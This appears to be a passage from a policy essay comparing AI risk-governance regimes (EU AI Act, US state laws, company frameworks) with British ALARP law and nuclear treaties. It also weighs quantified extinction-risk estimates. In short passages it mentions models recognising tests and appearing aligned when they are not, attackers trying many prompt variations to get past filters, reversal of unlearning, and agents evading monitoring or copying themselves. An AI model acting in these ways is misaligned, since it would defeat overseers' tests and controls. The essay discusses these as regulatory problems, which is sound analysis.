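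The EU's rules have stronger enforcement than voluntary company policies. The AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate" that risk whether or not they sign the Code of Practice, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so. The Commission could try to use that obligation to demand further risk reduction from a developer whose risk is already below its own threshold. But the Act does not say how much mitigation is enough, and a developer that had followed the Code would have a strong defence.

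#### The duty in Article 9

Article 9 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit. The developer must ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It must also eliminate or reduce the risks it identifies "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design and development.

Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects 4% of qualified disabled applicants, and a redesign would cut this to 1%. The developer might consider 4% acceptable because human recruiters do worse. Article 9, on its most natural reading, still requires the redesign if it is technically feasible.

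On paper, Article 9 is stricter than ALARP, because feasibility does not depend on cost and the article contains no test of gross disproportion. But it covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it refers to "an appropriate balance" between measures. A developer could argue that these phrases allow it to take cost into account.

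The developer must document how it manages risk and, if a national authority makes a reasoned request, show that the system complies. As in British law, much of the burden of proof therefore falls on the developer. For most high-risk uses, however, the developer checks its own compliance and needs no regulator's permission before putting the system on the market. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. It is therefore too early to know whether authorities will ask developers to reduce risk below an acceptable level.

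Article 9 and the Act's outright bans together come close to the combination that defenders of red lines want. The Act prohibits some practices whatever their benefits, and it requires developers of many risky systems that it permits to keep reducing the risk. EDRi's complaint about facial recognition still applies, because making a permitted system safer does not address the objection that police should not use it at all.

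### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk and apply safeguards. The law concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. HSE's criterion for major industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths but, unlike California's law, includes a maximum frequency.

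The law therefore doesn't set a risk limit or require developers to reduce risk below one, but it can make a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer promised in its framework to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and then failed to, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The risk of a penalty also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible.

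Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks defined by California law and the AI Act. The separation may simply make compliance easier to manage, but it could also leave a company's most ambitious promises outside the document that the state can enforce.

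New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed the ban. A court applying that test might have asked what else the developer could reasonably have done to reduce the risk.

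An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits could expose a company that ignores its own framework. They could enforce a duty to reduce risk below the limit only if the audit standard included that duty and the auditors had the expertise and independence that the Ministry of Defence's adviser on the Nimrod failed to provide.

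Companies are asking for more legislation, but not clearly for a duty to reduce risk below set limits. OpenAI's *AI policy window* calls for mandatory national rules based on capabilities, and supports California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, and the pace of development. He writes that developers can never reduce risk to zero but can make it "very small". A regulator would still need a rule for deciding when the risk was small enough.

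### Which rules contain a duty, and which have only tiers

| Rule or policy | Limit | Duty to reduce risk below it | Who must show that risk is low enough | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company's own threshold | None | The company | Nobody outside it |
| White House Accord | No general limit | Fix problems that checks identify | The company, to its auditor and board | Nobody outside it |
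| Anthropic's policy | Partly conditional on competitors | Significant effort to match better safeguards of comparable cost | Anthropic, in its Risk Reports | Its executives, board and Trust |
| OpenAI's policy | High and Critical capability levels | None with a clear test | OpenAI's staff | Its leaders and board |
| Google DeepMind's policy | Critical capability levels | None beyond each level's safeguards | The company | The company |
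| Shanghai framework | Red lines | Stronger safeguards in the yellow zone | The developer | Nobody outside it |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer's thresholds, with a safety margin | None with a clear test | The developer | European Commission |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Acceptable remaining risk | Reduce risk as far as technically feasible | The developer | National authorities |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Set by the developer | Only what the developer promises | The developer | State authorities, with auditors in Illinois from 2028 |

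Only Article 9 combines a limit with a general duty to reduce risk and outside enforcement, and it mainly concerns uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The Code and the companies' own policies cover the most capable models, which could help with biological weapons or escape human control. For those dangers, developers have thresholds and safeguards but no enforceable duty to keep looking for reasonable improvements.

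Among the company policies here, only Anthropic's upleveling commitment makes the cost of a better safeguard part of the test, although it compares that cost with a competitor's rather than with the risk the safeguard would remove. The Shanghai laboratory's yellow zone is the clearest attempt to require action before a red line. Either could fairly easily become a real duty. Anthropic could weigh a safeguard's cost against the risk it removes, whether or not a competitor has acted first, and move the commitment into the framework that California enforces. The Shanghai laboratory could specify when a developer in the yellow zone has done enough, though a Chinese regulator would still have to enforce it.

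## Can AI risks be placed in the three regions?

Regulators could place some AI risks in the three regions, at least roughly, but for the worst risks the region depends on whose estimate they use. To place a risk by number, a regulator needs to define the hazard and know how severe the harm would be and how often it would occur. For a chlorine tank, engineers know how poisonous the gas is, how many people live downwind and how often similar tanks have leaked.

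For a reactor, engineers combine two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it, such as a pump and its backup both breaking down. An event tree starts from one failure and works forward to the possible outcomes. They then assign a frequency to each branch, mostly based on records of real equipment.

AI developers mostly have capability tests and expert opinion to rely on, and very few accidents to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that companies use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. A test score shows that a harm is possible, but it doesn't measure many other things that affect the danger, such as who wants to misuse the model. Safeguards are then hard to justify because nobody has linked them to a particular accident. The gross disproportion test has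 the same problem, since it requires a value for the harm that a measure would prevent.

The short accident record doesn't help much. HSE warned in 2001 that too small a sample or too short a period can mislead, and that old accident rates may not hold once technology changes. A rule of thumb in statistics shows how much experience a regulator would need. If an accident has not happened in a given number of years, we can be 95% confident only that:

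yearly chance of the accident < 3 ÷ number of years observed

It would therefore take 30,000 accident-free years to show that a risk was below 1 in 10,000. A thousand identical machines could accumulate those years of operation in 30 years. But developers often replace AI models within months, and for a worldwide catastrophe there is only one world to observe.

### Measuring against a moving baseline

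Safety engineers normally estimate the total risk that remains after safeguards. Many AI developers instead estimate marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines. Some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's. The researchers warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises unnoticed because each comparison starts from a world that is already more dangerous.

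Suppose a regulator lets each new model add up to 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and two rival companies take turns releasing models, each using the other's latest model as the baseline. If each release adds 1 in 20,000, half the allowance, six releases raise the yearly chance by 3 in 10,000, although every release passes. The ceiling-as-floor critique is that companies will settle just under a limit, but here the danger could keep growing even if they stayed well under it.

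HSE anticipated a similar trick in workplaces, where an employer could keep each worker's exposure low by periodically replacing staff. HSE therefore assesses the risk to a hypothetical person who stays in the job for a fixed period. An AI regulator could likewise assess a developer's whole series of models, since a model replaced after six months may look safe only because the risk passes to its successor.

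Comparing AI with existing technology does not have to cause this drift. European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. A fixed baseline, such as the world without AI, would also prevent the drift, but that world becomes harder to observe every year.

Developers also tend to judge each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers seldom explain how they add the risks up, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out an otherwise safe model. Some industries let an operator offset an added risk with an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. On that basis, a developer might argue that better protection from hackers offsets the extra help its model gives bioterrorists. The British limit would not normally allow this, because benefits cannot justify an intolerable risk.

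### The arithmetic of an event that kills everyone

For human extinction, HSE's limit for individuals and its limit for large accidents give wildly different answers. If an event would kill everyone, each person's yearly chance of dying in it is the same as the yearly chance of the event. The limit for members of the public would therefore allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year:

chance over a century = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 1%

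With 8 billion people alive, this equals an average of 800,000 deaths a year. The figure is so high because HSE designed the limit for people exposed to a single plant. If 5,000 neighbours all faced that risk, the plant would kill one of them every two years on average.

The criterion for large accidents becomes stricter as the number of deaths rises. Extended to the whole population, it gives:

highest tolerable frequency = 0.01 ÷ 8 billion = about 1 in 800 billion a year

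This limit is 80 million times stricter than the individual limit. Nobody could demonstrate a risk that low. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, so even a perfect record of its history could not show that extinction from natural causes was that unlikely.

HSE never meant either criterion for this purpose. It doubted that its figure for large accidents was suitable even for dam failures. The public limit applies to risks that people bear "in the wider interest of society", which assumes that society will survive to benefit. HSE also gives more weight to hazards that could affect future generations, so 1 in 10,000 is almost certainly too lenient for extinction. A workable limit would presumably be somewhere between the two figures, but the framework provides no way to determine where.

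### What published estimates would imply

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that he personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, which is about 100 times HSE's limit for the public and ten times its limit for workers. It is also about the risk of climbing solo every weekend, though climbers choose that risk. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) reports that European standards for grandstands and concert halls set a target of about a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of structural failure, 100,000 times lower than 1% a year.

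On such an estimate, the prohibition would apply before ALARP did, so a developer could not justify going ahead by arguing that further safeguards cost too much.

Hubinger's figure, however, reflects his worry about future systems that could improve themselves. He considered the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. The yearly chance might therefore be negligible at first and far above 1% later. A regulator that assessed only models already in use would find nothing to prohibit, and might notice the change too late.

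The figure also covers all developers together. If five companies contributed equally, each would account for about 0.2% a year, still 20 times the public limit. HSE normally asks dutyholders to consider only risks under their own control. A railway operator, for example, need not work out whether higher fares would lead passengers to travel by car, which is more dangerous. A developer cannot control its rivals, but it does control the risk its own models add.

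Other forecasters have given much lower figures. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events, was 0.4%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives both figures, which predate most of the recent progress in AI.

| Estimate | Roughly per year | Compared with the public limit |
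|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% in a decade | More than 1 in 100 | More than 100 times higher |
| Median expert, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | About 4 times higher |
| Median superforecaster, 0.4% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | About half |

The superforecasters' estimate would put AI risk in the tolerable region under the limit for individuals, but all three estimates would be intolerable under the criterion for large accidents. A developer that could choose both the forecaster and the criterion could therefore choose which region its risk falls in.

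Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to Hubinger giving a number at all. Gold argues that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no data or model produced the figure, yet the public will take it for an expert measurement. Axios similarly says that inside a laboratory such odds can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". Gold is right about where the number came from, and a court could hardly close a company based on it. But Hubinger's estimate would have to be 100 times too high for the risk to fall below the public limit, and a lack of data doesn't show that it is. HSE tells its assessors not to treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none.

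The duty to reduce risk would be enormous even on the lowest estimate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) points out that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. Lowering the superforecasters' 0.4% to 0.3% would be a cut of that size. At £2 million a life, it would be worth over £16 trillion, more than five times Britain's yearly economic output. A developer could hardly call the cost of a measure that achieved this grossly disproportionate. But it could dispute whether the measure would reduce the risk that much, which is as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

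### Why more data may not settle it

A safeguard against deliberate misuse doesn't have a stable failure rate like a valve's, because attackers search for the conditions in which it is most likely to fail. If a filter stops 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests, someone who tries 1,000 independent variations has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. They can then share the wording that worked, and the filter may fail every time someone uses it. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

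Attackers also make a backup less useful than usual. Two independent valves that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million, but two filters trained on similar data may miss the same trick.

Another weakness of testing a model's behaviour is that the model may recognise the tests. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to see how the models would act unobserved. The researcher expects models to seem increasingly aligned even when they are not. If a model behaved dangerously in 1 in 1,000 tests, an engineer could not simply enter that rate in a fault tree, because the rate in real use might be much higher.

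The researcher thinks future experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" about unconstrained behaviour. That may be too pessimistic, because developers can also monitor real use and compare it with their predictions. But monitoring is a poor way to learn about a rare catastrophe, since the first clear observation might be the catastrophe itself.

British inspectors can often avoid such arguments by starting from good practice. AI developers have many possible safeguards, but researchers don't know how well they last. Removing dangerous material from the training data comes closest to an inherently safe design. Ziosi and colleagues report evidence that this can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. "Unlearning" is meant to remove a capability after training, but attackers can often restore it by training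 the model a little more. If a regulator adopted this kind of safeguard as good practice, it could be officially approving something that users can undo.

Ziosi and colleagues also question whether safety cases suit AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and a safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has identified. Ziosi and colleagues fear that safety cases could create a false sense of safety about the unpredictable failures that would do the most harm.

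### Regulating without a reliable number

The British framework depends only partly on numbers. HSE has a chart for choosing a method when the evidence is poor. The less certain the likelihood of harm, the more its assessors concentrate on the consequences, and where those are uncertain too, they work from assumed consequences. As both become more uncertain, assessors approach what HSE calls ignorance, in which people don't even know which factors matter. HSE responds to ignorance by consulting widely across disciplines and publishing its thinking early.

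Focusing on consequences works fairly well for the risk that AI helps someone make biological weapons. Scientists understand what a pandemic can do, but nobody knows how many people would try to start one. A regulator could assume that somebody will try, then assess how much a particular model would help them. Britain already regulates the release of genetically modified organisms more by how severe the consequences could be than by how likely they are. Loss of control over an AI system is much closer to ignorance, because experts disagree about both how it would happen and how likely it is.

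HSE also compares a new hazard with a familiar one and borrows the familiar hazard's strict controls. A model that gives expert laboratory advice might, for example, face restrictions similar to those on dangerous pathogens. The comparison would at least give inspectors somewhere to start while AI developers worked out their own good practice.

These methods don't show a regulator when to stop. A regulator that always assumed the worst would place every advanced model in the intolerable region, and the other two regions would go unused. One partial solution is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does reasonably well in most of them. An AI regulator could compare full release, restricted access and delay in this way without agreeing on a single probability. Ziosi and colleagues caution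 that such techniques are largely untested for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

### Attempts to calculate the risk

Some researchers are trying to produce the missing numbers. As Ziosi and colleagues summarise it, the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with a few representative scenarios, such as a criminal gang sending ransomware to small businesses. The researchers break each scenario into steps and estimate how often attackers would succeed at each step without AI. They then use a model's benchmark scores to estimate how much the model would change those success rates, and combine the results.

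*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cyberattacks. The steps of an attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. The researchers link these steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Repeated random sampling from the network produces a range of possible harm instead of a single figure. The baseline is a world without AI, so the estimates can show a rise in total risk that comparisons between successive models could hide.

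Expert judgement still has to fill many gaps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating an expert's estimate as a degree of belief that new evidence can change. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 1% chance that a model could guide a novice through an entire attack. The model then produces a test result that is ten times as likely if it has this ability as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule:

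new estimate = (0.01 × 10) ÷ (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) ≈ 9%

An expert who started at 10% would now be at about 53%. With so little evidence, the estimate still depends mostly on the starting belief, which a recent, well-publicised failure may have inflated.

Cyberattacks are the easiest AI risk to place in a region, because they happen constantly and their victims can measure their losses. Loss of control has no such history. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical estimates made without this evidence can seem more precise than they are and hide uncertainty. Zamalloa-Chion fears regulation that requires "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". A legal limit of 1 in 800 billion would almost guarantee such estimates, since a developer could comply only on paper.

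An AI regulator could reject any risk estimate lower than the evidence could support, as Britain's HSE did when it capped the reliability that anyone could claim for safety software. A developer that needed to reach a lower risk would have to add a different kind of protection, such as physically isolating the system.

### Can a ban on a behaviour be a level of risk?

A regulator can convert many behavioural red lines into risk levels fairly easily. For example, a rule that AI systems must not copy themselves without authorisation describes an event, so a regulator can ask how likely it is and how much harm it would cause. As written, the rule allows no chance of this happening, but no developer can prove that a complex system will never do something, so somebody must decide how much confidence is enough. If the regulator settled on a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the red line would become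 a limit of tolerability, and the duty to reduce risk could apply below it. Campaigners might reasonably object that the line was no longer absolute.

A ban on an activity avoids this problem. Britain's ban on 2-naphthylamine forbids making or using the chemical, and a manufacturer can be certain of complying by doing neither. Similarly, a government can be certain that it has not given an AI system control of nuclear weapons. But a developer cannot be certain that a system it has built will never deceive anybody. A ban on a system's behaviour, unlike a ban on a use, therefore nearly always involves an unstated probability.

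Some red lines concern practices that are wrong in themselves. A government that scores its citizens on their conduct has already committed the violation, so a yearly frequency would not capture what is wrong with the practice. Discrimination and other violations of rights are also hard to express as estimates of risk. HSE acknowledged in 2001 that some people find certain hazards morally unacceptable whatever the costs and benefits.

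A limit in the framework doesn't have to be a probability. HSE didn't express its maximum exposure limits for hazardous chemicals as a chance of harm, but inspectors could still measure whether employers had reduced exposure below them. An AI regulator would need a similarly measurable quantity for each red line, such as how often an agent tries to evade monitoring in every 1,000 tasks. A ban on social scoring has no obvious quantity to measure, so a duty to reduce the risk from systems the ban permits would have to apply to something else, such as the number of people whom a profiling system wrongly denies a service.

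## Could states agree on a duty as well as a line?

States have already agreed on a duty to reduce risk at nuclear power stations, so they could probably agree on one for AI. Enforcing it would be much harder. In Britain, the nuclear regulator, ONR, can refuse permission to run a reactor, and the courts can punish an operator that has done too little to reduce risk. No international body has that kind of power over a sovereign state or the companies inside it.

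A prohibition has no international court behind it either, but outsiders can often tell whether somebody has broken it. Inspectors can count chemical weapons, for example. But two honest governments could disagree about whether a company has done enough to reduce risk, because that is a matter of judgement. The prohibition's advantage is smaller for AI, because a model may behave differently during testing. According to The Future Society, participants at the 2025 London meeting on red lines warned that current monitoring tools might miss violations for this reason.

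### The three principles of radiation protection

Many countries have combined a limit with a duty in radiation protection for decades. The system comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) and has three principles. Under justification, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. Optimisation is the ALARA duty, which covers the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of each person's dose, taking economic and social factors into account. Dose limits cap the total dose that any one person may receive.

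Optimisation and dose limits correspond to the British duty and limit. Justification is a separate test that comes first. According to ICRP's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*, optimisation is intended only for situations that have passed that test. A similar order would help with AI uses such as police facial recognition, where campaigners object to the use itself as well as its errors. A government would have to decide whether the use did more good than harm before asking how to make it safer. A red line would settle that question in advance for the worst uses.

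The commission can only advise. Its principles reach national law largely through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which included them in its fundamental safety principles. Many states base their regulations on the agency's more detailed Basic Safety Standards, which eight international organisations sponsor, according to the IAEA.

AI experts could spread a duty in the same way, without waiting for a treaty. But a state can leave out any part it dislikes, as the United States now plans to do with ALARA.

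### A treaty that requires reasonably practicable improvements

The Convention on Nuclear Safety goes further because it is legally binding. Governments adopted it in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster, and by April 2026 it had 98 parties, 37 of which had nuclear power plants.

Article 6 of the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) closely resembles British law. Each state must review the safety of its existing plants and, where necessary, ensure that "all reasonably practicable improvements are made as a matter of urgency". If it cannot upgrade a plant, it should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy supply and the social and economic effects when choosing the date. Article 15 requires states to keep radiation doses both ALARA and below a limit, but each state sets its own limit.

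The Convention relies on national regulators to apply these duties, as it has no international one. Each state must give its regulator adequate powers, staff and money, and separate it from any body that promotes nuclear power. States must also license and inspect plants, and make the licence holder primarily responsible for safety. These are most of the conditions that make the duty enforceable in Britain.

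The Convention's weak point is enforcement, because it has no sanctions for a state that fails to do this. Each state reports to the others at least every three years and answers their questions. If states disagree about what the Convention requires, they must consult each other at a meeting.

The American plan to drop ALARA could test this arrangement, since the United States is a party and Article 15 requires ALARA. The NRC might argue that its graded approach achieves the same result. Other governments could dispute that at the next review meeting, in April 2029, but they could not overturn the American rule.

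### What peer review involves

Britain's latest submission, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), covers the Convention article by article in more than 200 pages and concludes that Britain complies fully. ONR, the regulator, prepared the report, so it was largely describing its own work.

It does disclose failures. In November 2023, for example, four of the eight gas circulators that cool a reactor at Torness, in Scotland, initially failed to run on their variable-speed drives after a planned shutdown. The others kept the reactor cool. Investigators found that the operator had been slow to do corrective work after a similar event earlier that year. A foreign reviewer could reasonably ask whether doing that work sooner had been practicable.

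Britain's only challenge from the previous review, however, was to consider how military action against nuclear plants in Ukraine might affect people in the UK. Britain responded by modelling how radioactive material would spread and working with other European authorities on protective measures. This emergency planning was useful but unrelated to whether British operators had made every reasonable improvement.

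Visits by experts seem to be more demanding. An IAEA mission to Britain in 2019 made 24 recommendations. A follow-up team in 2024 found that Britain had dealt with 19 of them, and the team made four new ones. The comparison is rough because the mission covered all civil uses of radiation, not only nuclear power. Britain also hosted the mission voluntarily, and a state with more to hide could decline.

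### How well have states complied?

The Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) gives the latest figures, from the review meeting in April 2026:

| Step in the review | Result |
|---|---|
| Submitting a national report | 13 of 98 parties submitted none, and 11 were late |
| Asking written questions | 33 parties asked none |
| Answering written questions | Parties answered all but 79 of 5,481, though 156 answers were late |
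| Attending the meeting | 87 parties attended, but 8 of them gave no presentation |

None of the 13 parties that failed to report has a nuclear power plant, which makes the gap less alarming. But China's report was late, and Mexico, which has reactors, asked no written questions. The parties also noted that different groups of countries had used different evaluation methods. A state's result may therefore depend partly on which group reviews it.

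These figures measure participation, not safety. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed the Convention's then 64 parties for *Nuclear Safety* (2010). Half replied, and they ran 404 of the world's 437 reactors. Nearly all the respondents thought the Convention had helped strengthen nuclear safety. Chinese and Pakistani representatives said it had influenced their governments to make their regulators more independent. After questions from other countries, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation standards with its states and nuclear companies.

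This is encouraging, but governments were judging a process they run themselves. Half of those that replied also said the lack of performance measures limited the Convention's usefulness. Most wanted to keep the debates confidential, and some said confidentiality had made their reports more comprehensive. But confidentiality also makes it harder for the public to find out whether a government took a criticism seriously.

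Fukushima is the strongest evidence against relying on peer review. In 2010 Japan reported that it "has ensured implementation" of the Convention (Hibbs, 2015, *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*). The following March, a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The original design had allowed for 3.1 metres, and a later assessment had raised this to 5.7. Water flooded all but one of the emergency generators, and three reactors lost their cooling.

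Čavoški (2013) argues in *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that Japan breached several articles of the convention, including the Article 6 duty to improve existing plants. The regulator had received the operator's tsunami assessments but had not given the operator specific instructions to act. As with the knitting industry's noise limit, nobody effectively pressed the operator to do more than meet a figure. No state had brought a claim against Japan when Čavoški wrote. One explanation she cites is that governments avoid such claims because others could use the precedent against them.

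Peer review also depends on a state controlling its own plants. At the 2026 meeting, one party said it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. The UK Government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said Russia's presence at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant prevented Ukrainian authorities from regulating it effectively.

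### States accepted a flexible duty but rejected a firmer standard

After Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA safety standards and reviews compulsory. Hibbs writes that China, India and the United States rejected such ideas as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

Switzerland then proposed a narrower amendment. Designers would have to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. States would also have to apply these aims to existing plants when identifying and making "appropriate safety improvements". The United States and other countries with older reactors feared that they would have to close plants that were too expensive to upgrade. Most European governments supported the amendment, as they had long required operators to keep upgrading their plants.

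The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that a diplomatic conference in February 2015 could not agree on the amendment. The conference unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration instead, which has similar aims but is not legally binding. For existing plants, the IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) calls for regular safety assessments and for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements "in a timely manner". States also promised to report on what they had done.

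Nuclear governments found a vague duty to reduce risk easier to negotiate than a clear prohibition. They accepted the duty in 1994 and repeated it in 2015, but kept control of their dose limits and refused a firmer common standard. The vagueness probably helped, because each government could decide for itself what was reasonably practicable. States might therefore find it easier to include a duty in an AI treaty than to agree on a strict line, though the duty could be correspondingly weak.

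A smaller group of states can agree on more. The EU's 2014 nuclear safety directive requires member states to review each other's work on a chosen topic every six years. After leaving the EU, Britain voluntarily joined the latest review, which covered fire protection. The reviewers found three areas for improvement, all of which ONR had already identified.

### Shipping applies ALARP when states write the rules

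The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses ALARP at a different stage, when it is deciding what rules to make. Its method, Formal Safety Assessment, began with a British proposal in 1993 and was partly a response to Piper Alpha, according to IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment*. Analysts identify the hazards, estimate the risks, and compare the costs and benefits of possible safety measures. Risks between the intolerable and the negligible should be made ALARP. The analysts then recommend rules to the member states.

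Under this method, governments decide together what is reasonable, and shipowners follow the resulting rule. An inspector can then check whether a ship has the required equipment without reopening the argument about cost. But owners have no general duty to look for anything better, and could come to rely on compliance alone, as offshore operators did before Piper Alpha.

Formal Safety Assessment can help only if states use it. *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), by IACS, the association of societies that set technical standards for ships, calls the method useful for complex safety problems. The title suggests that the method's supporters think it deserves more attention.

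An international AI body could use a similar method to decide which safeguards every state should require. It would need to update those requirements often to keep up with new models and new attacks.

### Two designs for an AI treaty

A *line-only* treaty would set the prohibition and leave everything below the line to national law. A *line-and-duty* treaty would also require each state to make developers reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable even below the line, and to report on how it enforced this duty.

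| | Line-only treaty | Line-and-duty treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Outsiders check for violations of the prohibition, if reliable tests exist | They also check national laws and regulators, but can rarely judge individual safety decisions |
| Uniformity | The same prohibition everywhere, with very different safeguards below it | A common duty, which national regulators may interpret differently |
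| Ease of agreement | A shorter text, but every state must accept the same line | More to negotiate, though states may accept a flexible duty quite readily |

The line-only treaty is simpler because it lets each country choose its own duty to reduce risk. Britain could apply gross disproportion, the EU could require whatever was technically feasible, and another country could require nothing beyond the line. But that last country would still comply fully, so the treaty would allow governments to treat the line as the whole standard.

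Cross-border harm makes this worse. Take the earlier example of a filter that costs $3 million a year and prevents $120 million of expected damage from biological attacks. Suppose that only 2% of the damage would occur in the developer's own country:

benefit at home = 0.02 × $120 million = $2.4 million a year

A government that counted only harm at home would conclude that the filter cost more than it was worth. Other countries would lose most of the benefit, and their safety laws might not apply to the foreign developer. Nuclear accidents also cross borders, but the people near the plant usually face the greatest danger, so their government has a strong reason to act. A treaty duty for AI would need to state that harm abroad counts as much as harm at home.

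A treaty with both a line and a duty could borrow much of its text from the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Reviewers could check whether a state's law contained the duty, whether its regulator could stop a release, how many technical staff the regulator had, and how often it had sent back a safety case. A regulator that had never asked a developer for an improvement would deserve close questioning. These checks would be much easier than assessing every model again, though they would not show that every decision was right.

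Reports every three years would be too slow for AI, and Fukushima shows that written assurances are not enough. Annual reports and compulsory visits by outside experts would strengthen the review, but they would be the hardest part to negotiate. China and the United States resisted compulsory reviews of nuclear plants, and both would probably be more protective of AI systems with military value. Participants in London expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions. They also saw coordination between China and the United States as a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control, so even the line-only treaty would face this problem.

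### Who has proposed something similar?

The Global Call is closer to the line-only treaty, because it asks governments for red lines and robust enforcement. The London participants suggested some parts of a line-and-duty system, such as requiring safety cases once a model reached a set level of capability, and having computing providers keep logs so that regulators could see where companies were training powerful models. They offered these as ways to enforce red lines and monitor developers, but did not offer a general test for how much risk reduction is enough.

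The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI already has part of the line-and-duty structure. It requires states to adopt measures to prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to consider whether certain uses of AI need a ban, and to report periodically to the other parties. But it sets no common red line, has no equivalent of the reasonably practicable test, and does not oblige states to apply it to national security.

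Governments could also make the prohibition binding and put the duty in a political declaration. The Vienna Declaration took effect immediately because it needed no ratification. By contrast, Hibbs noted that a 2005 amendment to the convention on protecting nuclear material was still not in force ten years later. A declaration would let states begin reporting on the duty while they negotiated the prohibition, but a government could later abandon the duty without breaking the law.

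## Does an enforced duty answer the objection?

An enforced duty to reduce risk answers much of the ceiling-as-floor critique if a competent regulator can check what developers do below the line and stop a release. It works best against the claim that developers stop reducing risk once they are under the line. It does little to change how the public interprets a prohibition, and competition between AI developers would make the duty harder to uphold than it is in nuclear power.

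### The argument step by step

The reply to the critique rests on three features of British safety law:

1. Staying under the limit does not discharge the duty.
2. The operator must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.
3. An independent regulator can check that proof, stop the activity and prosecute.

If all three held for AI, a developer could not safely treat a red line as its standard, because staying under the line would not protect it from the regulator. This is an inference from British law, and no court has tested it on AI.

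As a statement about the law, the conclusion follows from the first feature alone. But the critique is about how people behave, and the knitting industry treated 90 decibels as its standard even though the law required it to do better. The reply therefore also depends on developers expecting somebody to ask what more they could do.

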